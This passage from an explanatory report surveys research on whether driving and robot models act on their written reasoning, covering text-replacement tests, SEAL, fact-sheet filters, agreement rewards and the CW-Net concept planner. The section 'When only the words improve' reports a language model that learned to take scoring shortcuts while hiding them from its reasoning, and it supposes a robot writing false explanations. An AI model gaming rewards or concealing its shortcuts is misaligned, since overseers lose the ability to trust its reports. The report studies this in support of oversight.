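The trajectories were less consistent. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason for nudging right was a truck blocking the left side of the lane. Without the truck, its stated plan changed to nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, yet its trajectory stayed roughly the same. The study gives examples of such mismatches but no rate, so it is hard to know how common they are.

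A trajectory can stay the same even when the stated reason is faithful. A car that stops for a pedestrian at a red light should still stop when the pedestrian disappears, because the light alone requires it. The truck scene is more troubling because the model's text described a different manoeuvre, which the model then did not carry out.

### Left, right and a bend in the road

In the KAIST study's simplest test, the researchers checked which side the trajectory ended on in scenes where the model's text specified going left or right.

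| Model and scenes | Ended on the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

ORION stated a definite direction too rarely to support a conclusion. For both Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the endpoint about as well as a coin toss. Manalu and colleagues count the other 84 Alpamayo-1.5 scenes as self-contradictions.

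That conclusion is probably too strong, because the endpoint is a poor measure of a small nudge. Alpamayo's trajectory covers 6.4 seconds, or 64 metres at 10 metres per second. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, staying in its lane would carry the car about 4 metres to one side of a straight line. If the road bends to the right, a car that moves half a metre to the left to pass a parked truck would still end up well to the right of where it was heading. It may also have passed the truck and returned to the middle of the lane before the 6.4 seconds end.

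The examples in the study suggest that many of Alpamayo's stated directions are nudges of this kind. If most are, a result near 50% would be expected even from a car that did exactly what it wrote. AutoVLA's endpoints lie 7 metres apart on DriveLM, which is more like a turn or a lane change and would show up on most roads. What each model writes determines which scenes are used to test it, so the two percentages probably describe different manoeuvres. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and if that instruction already includes the turn, it could explain both the text and the trajectory.

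A fairer test would measure the car's position relative to its lane as it passes the obstacle. Another would insert "nudge left" and then "nudge right" in the same scene, so that the bend in the road stays the same, and check which way the trajectory shifts. Without such a test, the figure of 71 out of 155 shows only that an observer cannot predict Alpamayo-1.5's endpoint from its stated direction, not that the car does the opposite of what it writes in half of all cases.

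AutoVLA's text and trajectory agreed in 93% of the DriveLM scenes, but replacing its stated reasons with false ones barely changed the trajectory. The edits suggest that the reasons mostly did not guide the car, even though a safety driver who watched it for a month would see stated turns followed by real turns and might reasonably conclude that they did.

### One green light

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that Alpamayo-1.5's text had no visible influence on its trajectory.

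This finding rests on a single scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives: a pedestrian is approaching the crosswalk; the signal has turned red and the car must brake at once; speed up; turn left; and turn right. If the text mattered, the five trajectories should have diverged, but for Alpamayo-1.5 they overlapped. Removing the text also left the trajectory essentially unchanged.

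The researchers then hid the camera images, the car's recent motion, or both. OpenREAD, another driving model, began to follow the inserted text when the images were hidden, and followed it more when the motion data was hidden too. Alpamayo-1.5 ignored the text even then. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the part of the model that produces the trajectory never reads the text.

In both studies, Alpamayo-1.5 does not need its text to produce its usual trajectory. The results differ on whether false text can change that trajectory, and there are several possible reasons.

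The most obvious difference is the number of scenes. An average effect of 0.64 metres could come from a shift of 6.4 metres in a tenth of the scenes and none in the rest, in which case a single scene would probably show nothing. In the green-light scene, the images and the car's own acceleration also strongly indicate the same action. The text might have more influence in an ambiguous scene, such as one with a half-blocked lane.

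The measurements and data also differ. Chembu and colleagues judged whether the plotted curves visibly spread out, while the KAIST team measured distances and averaged them, so it could detect effects too small to notice on a plot. The KAIST team also used recordings in the format that Alpamayo was built for, whereas Chembu and colleagues used the nuScenes dataset, with images half a second apart.

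The text made no difference even when the model had no images or motion data, which is odd because the model had little else to guide it. The model may ignore its text in that situation, or the inserted sentences may not have properly reached the network that produces the trajectory. The KAIST study is the better guide here because it covers hundreds of scenes and its edits did change the trajectory. The finding of "no effect" comes from one green light and doesn't establish a general fact about the model.

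The rest of CausalDriveBench is much larger, with 7,285 questions about which objects in a scene affect the car. A green light may be the reason the car is moving, a pedestrian on the pavement would matter only after stepping out, and a parked van may not matter at all. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family Alpamayo-1.5 is built on, scored 70.6%. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a model that often cannot tell relevant objects from irrelevant ones is unlikely to give reliable reasons for its actions.

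Chembu and colleagues also asked the models what trajectory would have followed if a premise had been different, for instance if a light had been red. ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of 1,000 cases. Alpamayo-1.5's stayed the same in 34%, and changed in a clearly appropriate way in only 16.8%. Words in a question seem able to change Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory, though some of the change may come from the unusual format, since most of these questions ask about past movement.

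Across the 13 models in the benchmark, those that answered questions better did not drive more accurately. This result compares different models, so it doesn't show that language and action are disconnected within a model, as is sometimes inferred. A model that drives poorly could still act on the reasons it states.

### Driving from recent motion

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that the models they trained relied mostly on the car's own recent motion, rather than the text, to guide the car.

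The researchers built a collection of about 50,000 driving examples that keeps the images, the reasoning and the "priors" separate. The priors are the car's current state, recent positions and navigation goal, all given to the model as text. The researchers then trained versions of the same model with different parts of the data missing and scored each version's next three seconds of driving against a human driver's.

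The full version scored 92.56 out of 100, a version trained without reasoning scored 92.58, and a version with neither reasoning nor images scored 92.92. Removing the priors but keeping the images and reasoning lowered the score to 54.56. In simulations where the car's earlier choices affected its later position, removing the priors lowered the score less, from 92.38 to 79.19, but the version with neither reasoning nor images again matched the full one.

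On most roads, a model can score well by assuming the car will keep moving as it has been. A car that has been moving straight ahead at 10 metres per second will usually be about 30 metres further along three seconds later, and a model can work this out without looking at the road. The assumption fails when a child runs out in front of the car, which is when a passenger would most want the stated reason to be true.

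Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether one particular model uses its text, because a model trained without reasoning may have learned another way to drive. Song and colleagues partly answer this objection. They took the full version of their model, replaced the decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene, and let it continue. The score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. The score can miss changes in the car's path, since two different trajectories can be equally close to the human driver's, but it should have dropped a good deal further if the car had often followed the wrong decision.

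Another of their tests produced the clearest mismatch in any of these studies. They left the images unchanged but mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion, so that a drift to the left looked like a drift to the right. They used a version of the model also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded accurate positions and speeds and correct formatting. In every sample they inspected, the model wrote correct reasons for going one way and then planned a trajectory the other way.

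The text gave no hint of what was actually steering the car, so an engineer who read it would have looked for the fault in the wrong place. This matters even though a false motion history is artificial and it is sensible for a car to take account of its own speed.

### Commands and trajectories

The text-replacement experiment by Lin and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto seems at first to contradict all this. In one of their tasks, a model looks at signs and arrows in underground car parks, writes its reasoning, and gives a command such as "turn right". They replaced every piece of reasoning with the same text, which describes a right-turn exit sign and concludes that the car should turn right. The model's F1 score for correct commands fell from 72.14 to 11.84 out of 100.

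In a second version, the researchers kept the model's own description of each scene and reversed only the direction words. The score was 16.80, which shows that the command depended heavily on the text. They take this as proof that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning and does not just copy words. But the reversed text still contains the words "turn right" shortly before the model writes a command, so copying would produce the same result.

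In the other task, where the model plans five points towards a target such as a parked silver car, changing the text raised the trajectory error only slightly. Replacing the text with an unrelated scene raised the average error from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, and reversing the direction words raised it to 1.88 metres. These figures measure the distance from the correct trajectory, so the model's trajectories may have moved further from its original ones than the figures show. The reversal also left some samples unchanged, because not every text in this task mentions left or right.

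The researchers have another measure that points the same way. They calculated how much less probable the correct output became when they blanked out the content of the reasoning:

contribution of the text = log p(output | images, instruction, text) − log p(output | images, instruction, blanked text)

The average was 1.81 for commands, so the real text typically made the correct command about six times as probable. For trajectories it was 0.09, a factor of about 1.1. Replacing the images with a black frame affected trajectories more than commands, with factors of about 1.6 and 1.3 respectively.

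So the same kind of model can depend on its written reasoning for a decision of a few words but depend on it very little for a series of positions. This fits the driving studies, which all measured trajectories. It also means that testing one output doesn't show whether another depends on the reasoning. A car could base its decision to turn on its reasoning and still choose its exact path through the junction almost entirely from the images.

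Lin and colleagues do not recommend strengthening the link between the stated reason and the action. In their car-park task, a model that gave its command before its reasons scored 74.50, compared with 72.14 for one that reasoned first and 73.49 for one trained without reasoning. The reasoning averages 130 tokens (words or parts of words) and the command takes three, so the command-first model can also deliver its command about 44 times faster if it stops generating text there.

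Those are good reasons for a carmaker to put the explanation last. An explanation that comes after the decision could still be accurate, but editing its text can't show this, because the decision has already been made. Researchers would have to change the images or the instruction and see whether the decision and the explanation changed together.

### Stopping a robot arm's reasoning early

Tests on robot arms are scarcer. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, mainly wanted to speed up an arm that writes a long text before every movement. The text runs through fixed stages, including the task, a plan, the current step, the direction to move and the visible objects. To check that their faster method did not turn the text into decoration, they forced the model to act after each stage and compared the result with the movement it chose after the full text:

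AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

Here A is the final movement, Aᵢ is the movement after the first i stages, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences in each part of the movement. AF stands for "action faithfulness". A high score means that the remaining stages would have changed the movement.

When the model wrote no reasoning, the score was notably low, meaning that the arm chose nearly the same movement as it did with all of the reasoning. The score should have been high if the text as a whole mattered. The researchers think it was low because they started from OpenVLA, which had already learned to move without writing. They may well be right, but that does not make the text any more faithful.

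The higher scores at later stages are harder to interpret. Cutting a text off partway gives the model an input unlike anything in its training, which could disturb the movement regardless of which words are missing. A useful control would be to stop at the same point in a paraphrase, or in irrelevant text of the same length. The score also adds together changes in position, rotation and gripper opening, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the arm was reaching for something else.

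The fastest version of the method lets the arm move before its text has been updated. In simulation, this cut the time per movement from 5.0 to 0.7 seconds and raised the success rate from 70.3% to 77.5%, but it generally lowered the faithfulness score. A person reading the text on a screen might see the reason for an earlier movement.

### From cars to other robots

The tests carry over easily from cars to other robots, and some become simpler. To find out whether a household robot goes to the pantry because the refrigerator is empty, a tester can put a bottle in the refrigerator and repeat the request, without editing any images. The result is also easier to interpret because the robot goes to either the pantry or the refrigerator, while in a driving test a bend in the road can confuse the result.

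The percentages for driving do not apply to household robots. A car's recent motion reveals a lot about its next few seconds, but the recent motion of a robot standing still in a kitchen doesn't indicate which door to open. The robot may use other shortcuts, such as heading for the pantry at the word "drink". To find them, testers would need to vary the request and the room as well as the stated reason.

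Lin and colleagues' results suggest that in other robots, the written text is more likely to drive the choice of a room or an object, which resembles giving a command, than the steering of a hand, which resembles planning a trajectory. In Google DeepMind's suitcase example, changing "rain jacket" to "sweater" in the written instruction would probably change what the robot packs, while changing "move the gripper left" to "move the gripper right" might do little. None of these studies tested Google DeepMind's robots, and a hospital or a household would need results for its own robot, with separate results for the choices and the movements it wants to leave unsupervised.

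## Making the action match the words

When a robot's movements do not follow from what it writes, its designers can try to correct the mismatch. Some methods check each movement against the text while the robot is working and discard movements that do not match it. Others train the model so that its words and movements agree more often.

### Sampling movements until one fits the plan

A robot arm can write that it will pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims to catch such errors before the arm moves. Its method, SEAL, uses the randomness in how a vision-language-action model chooses movements, so several attempts from the same image and text will differ. It does not retrain the model.

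Before each stage of a task, the arm writes its overall plan, what it has done so far and what it needs to do next. SEAL then follows four steps:

1. The model generates ten sequences of movements for the next item in the plan. Each sequence runs until the model would stop to write again.
2. Ten copies of a simulator play out the sequences and produce images of the results.
3. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, compares the images with the written step and answers yes or no to whether the robot has achieved it.
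4. The robot carries out the first sequence that gets a yes.

The researchers compared the same model with and without SEAL, running each task 50 times.

| Tasks | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in a new way | 81% | 91% |
| Added or replaced objects | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
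| New combinations of familiar tasks | 38% | 53% |

Simple arithmetic shows why repeated sampling helps. Suppose each sequence matches the plan with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five sequences matches is

1 − (1 − 0.6)⁵ = 0.99

The same arithmetic applies to bad plans. Suppose the plan is right 90% of the time and the judge never makes a mistake. With one sequence, the robot carries out a right plan on 54% of errands and a wrong plan on 6%. With five, the figures are 89% and 9.9%, so the robot completes nearly all of its wrong plans instead of 60% of them. A supervisor may still prefer this, because a wrong plan is visible in the text before the robot moves, whereas the text doesn't show when a movement will depart from the plan.

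In these simulations, most failures on familiar tasks came from the movements rather than from wrong plans, and one version of the model wrote a correct plan every time. That may not hold in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The assumption of independence overstates the chance of success. If each of ten attempts independently had a 38% chance, at least one would succeed 99% of the time, yet SEAL reached only 53% on new combinations of tasks. The attempts evidently tend to fail together. If the model has never learned to grasp a milk carton, ten tries are not much better than one. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on their smallest dataset, SEAL did not help with new combinations at all (16%, compared with 18% without it).

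The judge's mistakes also limit how often an accepted sequence matches the words. Suppose 60% of sequences match, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or 93%, of the accepted sequences match, and further sampling cannot raise that figure. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was holding an object, and did worse when something blocked the view.

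SEAL also had an advantage that no real robot has, because it predicted results using copies of the simulator the arm was working in. Its predictions were therefore close to perfect. In a real kitchen, the robot would need a detailed digital replica of the room or a model that has learned to predict the effects of its movements, and either could be wrong about whether a bottle will tip over. Delay is a smaller problem for household errands. The average time per movement rose from 147 to 347 milliseconds, although each answer from GPT-4o took 7 to 10 seconds in the background, which is longer than a car could wait.

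Wu and colleagues call the problem a lack of "embodied CoT faithfulness", meaning that the outcome does not match the written plan. SEAL gives the text some influence, but only over what the robot does next. If someone changed "soup" to "butter" in the plan, the judge would start rejecting sequences that pick up the soup. If a robot writes "The refrigerator is empty, so go to the pantry", SEAL can check that it ends up in the pantry, but not that it went because the refrigerator was empty. It would accept the same trip from a robot that goes there whenever it reads the word "drink".

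### Rejecting paths that contradict stated facts

To give stated reasons more influence, a designer can turn them into rules that the robot's path must obey. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, tried this with a driving planner that proposes 32 paths and scores each one. They left the planner unchanged and had a separate vision-language model write a sheet of facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the vehicle ahead. A program then removes any path that

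- leaves the free width of road stated on the sheet by more than half a metre,
- comes within half a metre of a road user on the sheet,
- enters a lane that the sheet lists as oncoming,
- crosses the stop line at a light listed as red, or
- goes more than 3 metres beyond the distance listed as free.

The car takes the path with the planner's highest score among those that remain. If none remain, it keeps the planner's original choice.

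When the program removes a path because the sheet lists a red light, "the light is red" is a faithful explanation of the change, even if the light is actually green. Anyone can confirm this by reading the rule, without having to edit text and measure trajectories. But the explanation covers only the rejection. A neural network still chooses among the remaining paths for reasons that nobody has put into words, and when no path breaks a rule, the sheet has no effect.

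On a set of difficult scenes, the check raised the driving score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100, but it is less clear that the facts caused the improvement. The check scored 2.0 points higher than a control that switched to the planner's next-best path in the same scenes without consulting any facts. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.1 to 4.2, so the true difference could be zero. With exact facts taken from maps and annotations, the advantage over a similar control was 3.6 points and the interval excluded zero, so the rules are probably useful when the facts are right.

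The model missed about a third of the red lights in real camera images. The check changed the path in 1,221 of the difficult scenes, and the simulator confirmed the stated reason in only 40% of them. A safety driver in such a car would sometimes see it stop for a red light that was not there, and could report the error. A red light missing from the sheet is more dangerous because it does not change the path, so there is no stated reason to question.

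More accurate facts did not necessarily lead to better driving. Retraining the model on its most common mistakes improved its facts about traffic lights and distant vehicles, but the gain from the check fell from 2.4 to 1.2 points. Using the free-distance rule in a stronger driving system raised the score by 0.3 points on the difficult scenes but lowered it by 2.0 on ordinary ones. A false report of an obstacle can shorten a path that was already safe.

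Jain and colleagues also gave the fact sheet to two neural networks that helped choose the path, and neither drove better with it. When the researchers took the sheet away, one network changed its choice in more than a third of the difficult scenes, so it was clearly responding to the facts. Yet the path it chose was consistent with the sheet only about half the time. Both networks were weak planners, and a better design might use the same facts better. But an explicit rule lets someone auditing a car identify which fact changed the path, and higher scores alone would not make that possible with a network.

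### Rewarding agreement during training

SEAL and the fact check both add a filter to a finished model. NVIDIA instead tried to make the model itself more consistent, using a reward during the last stage of Alpamayo-R1's training. A program converts the planned trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the reasoning text, and compares the two. The reward is 1 if they agree on both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise, including when the program cannot interpret the text.

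*Alpamayo-R1* reports results from training a small version of the model with different combinations of rewards. A separate reasoning model graded the text from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation.

| Rewards | Text grade | Agreement | Trajectory error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Text and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
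| Text, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Adding the agreement reward raised agreement from 0.53 to 0.85 and brought the trajectory closer to the human driver's. It did not reduce close encounters with other road users, which fell substantially only when the researchers rewarded safety directly.

A model can earn the agreement reward by changing its trajectory to fit its text or by changing its text to fit the trajectory it would have chosen anyway. For example, the robot that names the pantry on 90% of trips drives there on 95% regardless of its text, so the two agree 86% of the time. If training taught it to write "pantry" every time, agreement would rise to 95%, but the text would still not affect the destination. SEAL avoids this second outcome because it fixes the plan before it chooses among the movements.

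Alpamayo-R1's lower trajectory error suggests that its driving did change. The text reward favoured descriptions of what the car should do, so a trajectory that followed the text more closely would also tend to be more accurate. In the KAIST tests, the later Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, also responded more to false reasons than the released Alpamayo-R1 did. Neither result shows how much of the extra agreement came from better driving and how much from better predictions of what the car was about to do.

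### Checking every step of the reasoning

A text can match the trajectory and still be a poor explanation. For example, "The road is clear, so stop" matches the movement of a car that stops, but a clear road is no reason to stop. The Stanford paper *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* therefore also checks the steps between the scene and the movement.

The researchers began by comparing Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes. For each scene, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each matched the image. The researchers then checked which version had planned the more accurate trajectory. Reinforcement learning reduced sideways error most reliably in scenes where the annotator preferred the new text, but it also reduced the error where the old text was better and where the two texts were similar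 and neither matched the image. The evidence is limited because the 200 scenes were split into many categories, leaving few in each, and because a better text could accompany a better trajectory without causing it. Still, the results show that more accurate driving does not guarantee a better explanation.

The researchers' own planner writes a description of the scene, a justification for the next move and a decision, such as yielding or turning right, before it outputs a path. They check five pairs for consistency: scene and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. Each check R gives 1 if the second item fits the first and 0 if it does not. The score for the whole output is the product:

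F = R(scene, description) × R(description, justification) × R(justification, decision) × R(decision, path) × R(justification, path)

A single contradiction makes F zero. For example, if a car describes a pedestrian on the crosswalk, justifies slowing down and decides to yield, but then accelerates, it passes the first three checks and fails the last two.

The researchers prove that F must equal 1 if the checks are perfect, each step determines the next, and nothing else influences the path. Consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness in this strict sense, but not sufficient, because the model may compute its path directly from the images or the car's recent motion and generate a matching chain of reasons alongside it.

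The proof also assumes that each step follows sensibly from the one before. A model that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes that it sees a pedestrian, and brakes because of that text would fail the first check, even though the text faithfully explains why it braked.

No perfect check exists, so the researchers trained a model called Pinocchio to estimate the probability that each pair is consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, labelled the training examples. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority view of four people 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent pairs, was 87%. During reinforcement learning, the planner receives

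reward = −(trajectory error) + Σ λ log c

where c is Pinocchio's probability for a pair, λ sets how much that pair counts, and the sum covers all five pairs. The full reward adds a third term for correct formatting and gives all three terms equal weight. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the planner gets feedback on each pair instead of a single zero for the whole output.

The researchers trained the planner on about 100,000 American driving scenes and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. Its outputs were consistent 61.4% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a planner rewarded for reasoning like an expert's and 43.4% for one rewarded only for accurate trajectories. Pinocchio's advantage over the expert-like planner came from the checks that involve the path. It did worse on the two that involve the scene description, where Pinocchio's own judgements were least accurate.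 Its trajectory error was about 4% higher than that of the planner rewarded only for accurate trajectories.

Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training examples and graded this test, so some of the 4-point advantage may reflect better imitation of Gemini's opinions. The researchers also trained a planner with a reward based on swapping in different reasoning, which targets the text's influence more directly. Its consistency was 43.9%, barely higher than with trajectory training alone. That planner might still have relied more on its text, which a consistency score does not measure.

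For the last test, the researchers used Gemini to add rare hazards, such as fires, falling cyclists and wrong-way vehicles, to 66 German scenes. They then checked whether each model recognised the hazard and responded because of it. The Pinocchio-trained planner succeeded in five cases (7.6%) and Alpamayo-1.5 in three (4.6%), too few to establish that one model is better. The Pinocchio-trained planner's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of cases, but its reasoning addressed the hazard in only 18.2%. Even after training for consistency, the planner often reacted to a danger that it had not put into words.

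None of these tests let the planner keep driving after its own mistakes. A small mismatch between the planner's words and its path may matter more once the car has moved somewhere the planner did not predict.

### When only the words improve

The main danger of training on explanations is that the model learns to write better text without acting better. In NVIDIA's experiment, when the researchers rewarded only the text, its grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 as it came to resemble the reference explanations more closely. But its agreement with the car's trajectory fell from 0.62 to 0.53, and the trajectory error grew slightly. Close encounters fell from 6.9% to 5.8%, so the driving did not get worse in every respect. Still, anyone who judged the car by its explanations would have seen a large improvement that was absent from its trajectories.

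Training on the text can do more harm when it teaches a model to leave out what a supervisor needs to know. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes such a case, though it involved a language model rather than a robot. To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing run in which the grading process could see that reasoning. A model graded this way can score better by not mentioning its shortcuts, which are ways to earn a good score without properly doing the task.

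During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grading process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning text made the model mention them less often. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released.

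A robot could learn the same habit. Suppose a household robot sometimes writes "I have not checked the refrigerator, but the pantry is usually right", and its trainers give that sentence a low score. The robot could start checking the refrigerator. It could also drop the admission, or write that the refrigerator is empty, and still go straight to the pantry. Dropping the admission takes no extra work, so the robot may well learn to do that first. Rewarding agreement between the robot's words and actions would not prevent this, because the robot would still write "go to the pantry" and then go there.

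This complicates the plan to compare a robot's words with its actions before giving it more autonomy. The agreement reward and Pinocchio both train on versions of that comparison, so a high score is weaker evidence than the same score from a model that never trained on it. Testers would learn more from a check that the manufacturer kept out of training, such as putting a bottle in the refrigerator and seeing whether both the robot's explanation and its destination change.

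## A self-driving car that decides through named concepts

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which researchers from MIT and Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026, chooses a self-driving car's path from scores for named concepts, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" and "Close to cyclist". The last stage of its planner receives only these scores, so that stage cannot choose a path directly from the images or the car's recent motion, as a driving model that writes reasoning text still can. The people in the car see the same scores on a screen.

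Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described the system in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. The *Nature* version reports different user studies, so the preprint's results may not all apply to it.

### Putting concepts between the scene and the path

The original planner is a neural network whose reasons nobody can read from its internal numbers. It doesn't work from camera images directly. A separate perception system first turns the sensor data into a description of the road users, the map and the route, and the planner then takes four steps:

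1. A generator proposes a set of possible paths.
2. An encoder condenses the scene into a list of numbers.
3. A second encoder combines that list with each path in turn, giving a new list of numbers for each path in that scene.
4. A reward layer turns each of these lists into a single score for how closely the path resembles human driving.

The car follows the path with the highest score.

The planner is a modified version of DriveIRL, which Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested on the Las Vegas Strip. DriveIRL usually proposes 50 to 150 paths, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. It learns to score them by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that starts from examples of good driving and works out a scoring rule that favours them. If r is the score of a path, DriveIRL treats the probability of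 the human driver's path as

P(human path) = exp(r of the human path) / Σ exp(r of each proposed path)

and adjusts the network to raise this probability. The planner in the CW-Net preprint learned in this way from 80 hours of human driving.

To build CW-Net, the researchers removed the reward layer and put two new layers in its place. The first, the concept classifier C, gives each path a score for every concept. The second, a new reward layer R′, turns those concept scores into a reward:

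r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

Here h is the condensed scene, τᵢ is the i-th path and E is the second encoder. The car takes the path with the highest r′.

The researchers trained the two new layers together and left the generator and both encoders unchanged. The classifier learned from labels for types of scene, and the reward layer learned to pick the path that the original planner would have picked. Because the rest of the network doesn't change, engineers can add CW-Net to an existing planner without retraining all of it, but the classifier can't recognise anything that the encoders leave out.

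The screen shows the concept scores of the chosen path as percentages. The highest percentage is not always the reason for the choice. In a made-up example with two paths, the reward layer multiplies the "stopped vehicle" score by 2 and the "close to another vehicle" score by −3, then adds the results.

| Path | Stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
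| Continue | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The car stops, and the driver sees scores of 70% for a stopped vehicle and 20% for a close one. The stopped-vehicle score was the same for the chosen path and a rejected one, so the choice between them depended on the close-vehicle score. That score was low on the screen because the car had chosen the path that kept its distance. A driver who sees only the chosen path's scores would naturally conclude that the car stopped because of the stopped vehicle. To find the actual reason, the driver would also need to see the rejected path's scores.

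### Driving performance and concept accuracy

Adding the concepts hardly changed the driving. The preprint reports a difference of less than 1% on every measure in nuPlan, a large driving benchmark that the researchers ran in simulation, but two of the error measures in its results differ by 1.1% and 1.3%, both in CW-Net's favour. Momchil Tomov, a Motional researcher and one of the study's senior authors, also gives a difference of less than 1% for the *Nature* version in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026).

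CW-Net learned to copy the original planner, so it should also have copied its faults. The researchers wanted faults to explain, so, according to Tomov, they deliberately used an earlier experimental planner with "notable gaps". The preprint mentions weak performance when starting from a stop.

The classifier was much less reliable than the driving. In the preprint, its mean accuracy on scenes it had not trained on was 54%. Its precision was 23%, meaning that the scene's label matched fewer than a quarter of the concepts it reported. Its recall was 77%, so it found about three-quarters of the concepts present. A driver who relied on the screen to describe the road would see many false alarms.

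These averages may not apply to the published system. Zewe reports that the *Nature* version trained on 130 million examples, each labelled with several concepts, and that this lets it identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. However, *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, an article in the AI newsletter The Rundown, notes that the paper's supplementary results still show classification errors.

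Like a written reason, a concept can be wrong about the road and still be faithful to how the car made its decision. A driver who sees a false alarm on the screen may therefore learn why the car made a mistake, provided they treat the alarm as information about the planner and keep watching the road.

### Three stops on a private track

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional test car and drove it on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat behind the wheel, and an engineer and a researcher rode along. A screen showed a map with the objects the perception system had detected, the planned path and the concept scores. The preprint describes three situations in which the driver misunderstood why the car stopped.

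In one test, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the score for "Close to another vehicle" was high and cars were parked nearby. When the driver manually steered away from them and switched self-driving back on, the score fell and the car moved off. This score also tracked the car's speed across the tests, closely enough to predict when the car would stop and start in this one.

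This is reasonable evidence that the parked cars mattered, but not evidence for the main design. In this test, the researchers used a variant that computes the concepts in parallel with the decision, so the scores on the screen did not determine the path. They were closer to a description of the planner's internal numbers. The driver still got a useful hypothesis and tested it, which suggests that an explanation can help someone find a fault without being part of the decision. But because the scores played no part in the decision, only the test could show whether the hypothesis was right.

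In another place, the car reliably braked next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the car stopped, with no vehicle ahead, so the researchers removed the cone and repeated the drive. The car stopped at the same spot, and its speed and concept-score curves were almost the same as before. The distances between the paired curves were 1.12 and 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

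The repeat drive shows that the cone wasn't necessary for the stop. It does not directly show that the concept score caused the stop, because the researchers did not change the score while holding the scene constant. The evidence that it did comes from the design, in which the score feeds into the choice of path, and from the rest of the data, where the car tended to slow down when this score went above 50%. Kenny and colleagues also acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why it recognised a stopped vehicle. An engineer would know that the planner had treated an empty stretch of road like training scenes with stopped vehicles, but would still have to find out what at that spot triggered this.

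In the third situation, a cyclist crossed in front of the car, swayed or stood still. The car stopped safely every time, and a driver who judged it by its record would have grown more confident. But the score for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. As the driver became aware of this, they began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

A later analysis showed that the driver was right to be careful. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit the cyclist. The car's rule-based safety systems overrode the planner and braked. The map on the screen could have made matters worse. It displayed whatever the perception system detected, so a driver who saw the cyclist there might have assumed the planner was taking the cyclist into account.

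The low score indicated a problem with how the planner handled cyclists, but the engineers needed a separate investigation to find the fault. The classifier might have failed to recognise a cyclist to whom the planner was reacting through some other concept. The preprint's account of the test attributes the result to the missing input, while its conclusion suggests that the training data may have included too few cyclists or that the training method may have been ineffective. More examples of cyclists would not help if the frozen encoders pass on nothing about them.

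### Explaining one part of the car

Tomov claims that the explanations determine the driving: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". But in the cyclist test, which Tomov describes a few paragraphs later, a backup system that doesn't use the concepts braked the car.

CW-Net explains only the planner's choice of path. Before that choice, the perception system supplies the objects the planner considers. If it misses a pedestrian, the concept scores will faithfully describe a decision made without the pedestrian, and nothing on the screen will indicate the omission. After the choice, a controller turns the path into steering and braking, and safety systems can replace the path.

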